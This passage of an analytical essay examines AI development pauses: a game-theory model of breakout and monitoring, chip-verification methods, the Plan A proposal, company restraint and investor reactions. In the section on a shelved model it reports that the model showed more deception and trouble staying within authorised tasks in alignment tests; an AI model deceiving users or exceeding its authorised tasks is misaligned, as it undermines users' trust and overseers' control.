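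In this model, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breaks out, and the rival does not respond (T) | 80% × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
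| Both pause (R) | 90% × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race (P) | 60% × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Pauses while the rival breaks out (S) | 80% × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a country breaks out and its rival discovers this in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. A country considering a breakout therefore compares a certain 2.5 from continued restraint with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is discovered in time. The gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. With a 12-month window, even monitoring that would take an average of 31 months to find a secret project is enough. A country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring at this level deters cheating but gives little protection if it happens.

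A shorter window requires more monitoring, which costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

The time available to detect and answer a secret project shrinks during a pause, even if both countries keep their word, because chip factories keep running. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. The leader's advantage in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Once it drops below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth. A pause becomes more expensive to police the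 longer it lasts, whereas Milinski's students had less to lose by continuing to contribute as their pot filled up.

Gan also changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Response window needed (months) | Month until which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
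| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold for nearly all of its planned 36 months, because after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would fail at the start, because the countries would need a longer window than they have on the first day. It would also fail at the start between two countries with equal computing power, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. If neither country added chips during the pause, the window would stay at 12 months.

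In matched safety research, both countries promise to do the same amount of research and let each other check. Unlike the pause itself, this gives each country something to show the other. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the table raises the payoff from pausing together to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

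All of these numbers are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. When the game uses the risks from Gan's own simulations, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout. Its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, so the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

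The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same simulations, a leader that waited out the 36 months while its rival broke out would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about finishing first would have much less to fear from such a breakout. On the other hand, the price of monitoring leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

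### What inspectors could check today

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly rely on monitoring chips, because developers need so many of them and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms supply the memory and one Dutch firm builds the machines needed to make the chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored data centre.

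Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by its cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to find. One with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

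A small hidden site might matter a good deal. In Gan's main example, a follower whose own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow still catches up in a year because it copies so much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the related problem that a cheat could look for better methods on secret chips and then train its model in a large monitored data centre. Inspectors might catch this by reviewing the methods used there, the paper suggests, but not if the cheat also trained its model in secret.

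According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists power monitoring and trade data analysis as usable now. The tools a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and methods of proving how a developer trained a model, are still in development. Governments could test some tools sooner by using them to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one that estimates a chip's location, without a site visit, from how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server.

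Several of the new tools are meant to do what the missile sensor did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the inspecting side records a coded fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If it later has doubts, the owner must show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This lets inspectors check for undeclared work at that site without constantly seeing everything that runs there.

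The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that none of these technologies was mature and that barely 50 people in the world were working on them. It wants the US government and industry to build test clusters and a fully verifiable data centre, and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres. IFP warns that until the tools improve, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it. If inspectors cannot tell dangerous training from ordinary use, the safest rule is to switch the data centre off, but its owner then also loses the income from existing models. Poor verification therefore makes restraint more expensive and cheating easier.

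### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in a scenario called *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would verify the agreement by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, locating all existing ones, and ensuring that every chip went to a data centre that both could audit. Companies would train models only in those data centres and make their research transparent.

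A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. If new chips were controlled, however, a secret project could use only the chips its owner had hidden at the start, so growth in computing power would shorten the response window less. A country could still expel the inspectors and use its audited data centres for a breakout. Its rival would know at once but would have less time to respond than in the first year.

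Transparent research would help each side see whether the other was cheating, but it would also make copying easier. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so opening up research would presumably shorten it.

Plan A's creators disagreed among themselves about secret projects, and *Additional Research for Plan A* describes their uncertainty as substantial. Critics have focused on what happens after inspectors find something. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but has no procedure for making decisions. Algorism, which considers Plan A the best blueprint so far, argues that the plan's weakest part is how people would behave. In Gan's game, every finding is public and true, but a real one might be an odd electricity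 bill and a rumour from a former employee. Officials would have to judge such evidence under pressure, with a few months to decide whether to end the pause.

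## What restraint has cost AI developers so far

Outsiders can rarely see what an AI company is training, so they know about restraint mostly from company announcements. There are now enough announcements to ask what each developer gave up by holding back, how long it held back and whether rivals did the same.

### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

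No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI kept to the letter's terms for a while, apparently because it had no such training run planned. Altman added that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety problems the letter had ignored.

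This is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks, because the companies had not agreed to anything. A company that refused to stop alone might still have kept to a pause if its rivals had too.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited weeks for a new model.

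OpenAI gave up some sales, but probably less than it had expected to earn from the model. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so caution also served OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI also kept what it had learned from building the model. Its rivals had no particular reason to follow, since the tests had found a fault only in OpenAI's model.

### Anthropic's four measures

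Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed principles for a federal law and described what the company was already doing by itself. Four of its measures restrict its own work:

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining of its next model | An earlier start | At least six weeks, from November to January |
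| Waiting before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | The model's help in building its successors | 14 days for each such model, as an experiment |
| Halting general release of new frontier models | Sales | Until safeguards catch up |
| Moving staff to safety work | The capability they would have built | Indefinitely |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic postponed it mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

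One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that if such a public pause were a sham, someone would blow the whistle. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they would be better able to judge than forum readers.

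Eadicicco (2026) reported the halt to general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The halt reduces Anthropic's revenue but not its capability, because the company can still use an unreleased model itself. Rivals also see less of what Anthropic has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain as the gap between building a system and deploying it grows, so a release halt alone could make rivals more suspicious. The 14-day wait and the evaluators reduce that problem a little.

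The staff transfer comes closest to a contribution to a common fund. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company still pays their salaries but forgoes the capability they would have built, so the transfer both slows its capability work and adds to safety research. If Anthropic publishes what these staff learn, its rivals can use it too.

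No rival seems to have postponed a training run in reply during the first few days. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and a commenter on LessWrong thought that OpenAI's safety problems had already delayed it by about as much that autumn. If so, the two companies slowed down in the same season for separate reasons.

Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. By his account, restraint attracts recruits, which makes up for part of what a developer gives up and gives others a reason to match it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that candidates sometimes exaggerate how much a policy mattered to them. He also disputes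 how consistent Anthropic has been, saying it only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a near-term sacrifice.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimated how much these measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The six-week delay of pretraining sets it back by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, although he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The group expects waiting periods to do more if a developer keeps them up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development:

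| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges. The second row also depends on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

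The six-week delay achieves so little because the rest of Anthropic's research went on. Progress in AI depends on experiments, training methods, chips and, increasingly, AI models that help with the work. While one training run is delayed, researchers can keep improving the methods it will use, and the company can use the idle chips for other experiments. A model that starts training in January should therefore be better than if it had started in November.

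Anthropic loses the use of the earlier model in the meantime. Suppose that model would have made the company's research 5% to 7% faster. Doing without it for 42 days would set that research back two to three days. This estimate is far cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it gives a delay of the same size. If the earlier model would have made research 50% faster, the same 42 days without it would set research back three weeks.

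The 14-day wait restricts access to the newest model, which is harder to replace. As AI does more of the research, research speed depends more on the quality of the model doing it, and the rule keeps that model at least two weeks out of date. Each new model also arrives later because its predecessors started work late, which is probably why the estimated delay doubles between the two milestones.

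Navies similarly built cruisers when the Washington treaty limited their battleships. To forgo much capability, a developer would have to limit something it cannot work around. Amodei proposes blocking models that pass a capability threshold before safety has caught up. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. That cap would cover experiments as well as training runs, so a developer could not simply move its chips from one to the other.

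Amodei may still be right that six weeks is substantial for Anthropic. A launch that comes six weeks late can lose customers to a rival, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have. A company therefore has little to gain by delaying alone, since it risks losing business and hardly reduces the shared danger.

But counting days of delay leaves out what the company does with the time. If Anthropic makes its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, the risk falls even though the model arrives on nearly the same date. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company would have some reason to want it even if it didn't care about safety.

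### How investors reacted

If forgoing capability were very expensive, a company's share price should fall when it announces that it will do so. Anthropic is a good test because it listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, after Amodei announced the training delay, its shares opened about 7% higher and finished the day up 15.86% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*). That added about $190 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

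Investors clearly did not punish the delay, but it is hard to believe that they valued it at $190 billion. The shares had been volatile since they began trading. They fell 6% before the market opened on their second day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and dropped below their offer price of $83 the following week. 정 credits part of the rise to bargain hunters as well as to greater trust in the company. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%. Alphabet, which had announced no delay, gained 7.4%.

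The cost of the delay would have been hard to see in any case. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. But it did not give up that revenue, because it went on selling its existing models. If the delay instead pushed every future profit back by six weeks, and investors discount profits at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or roughly $13 billion. A loss of 1% would not be visible in a share price that moves by 6% or 16% in a day. The loss would be larger if rivals used those weeks to take its customers, and much smaller if the AI Futures Project is right that the work slips by only a few days.

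Investors had reacted differently in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the whole industry to slow down. Shares in Nvidia, which sells the chips, fell by more than 3%. Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy them, rose, and Roytburg (2026) explained in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that some companies could profit from spending less on AI. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive gave the opposite advice at a conference the next day: "Run as fast as you can".

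*全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 财新网, reports that the brokerage Bernstein thought the market had little to worry about. Bernstein argued that a slowdown is not a pause, and that companies need chips mainly to run the models they already have. If Bernstein is right, developers could slow down and still keep most of their present income. But Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the pledges had worried some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI.

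### What companies asked for and what they promised

Developers have asked for far more restraint than they have practised. The companies gave up nothing as a result of the employee statement of July 2026, because the signatories addressed it to Washington rather than to their employers.

In his first essay, in September, Amodei set out three steps. Companies would give evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step alone, which means spending some money and giving up some secrecy but no capability. The other two steps depend on governments.

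On 29 September the White House published a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers controls, audits and board oversight but sets no limit on speed. A company can meet its terms by paying for auditors and staff, so the nearest thing the industry has to a joint commitment can be met with money rather than forgone capability. That fits the argument that paying is easier to agree on than holding back. But President Trump had just rejected a slowdown, and competition law discouraged the companies from arranging one themselves, so they may never have had the chance to choose between the two.

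Critics say that a slowdown would suit the companies already ahead, but Amodei seems to have become less open to a pause. In January 2026 he seemed willing to support an enforceable pause that every competitor joined. By November he still wanted to go slower, but he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

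One commenter on the LessWrong post tried to explain why Anthropic would refuse to stop alone. In the commenter's example, Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, which is Tan's saviour premium.

Nobody has tried a joint limit on speed, so no company has had the chance to break one. Each developer that held back did so while its rivals kept going, so it risked the sucker's payoff (S). Some were willing to do this for a few weeks when it meant giving up little, which is mildly encouraging. Their conduct gives no direct evidence about the temptation payoff (T), and little evidence about what would happen if the sacrifice were ten times larger or lasted for years.

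### China's response

China has so far responded mostly with suspicion. Amodei's third step offers cooperation on safety but promises to keep withholding chips, which makes it easier for the Chinese experts quoted in *Global Times* to see the calls to slow down as containment. The one practical step so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House moved to set up with China when it hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which may stop an accident from turning into a crisis but does not commit either side to developing more slowly.

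Lifland thinks Amodei says too little about China. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

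That plan treats a unilateral pause as a signal, and such a signal is convincing only if the side that pauses gives up a lot. If Anthropic's delay gives up two or three days of capability, it is a weak signal. A longer halt by all the American companies would be far more persuasive. But Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and a halt long enough to persuade Beijing could use up a good part of that lead before the negotiations were over.
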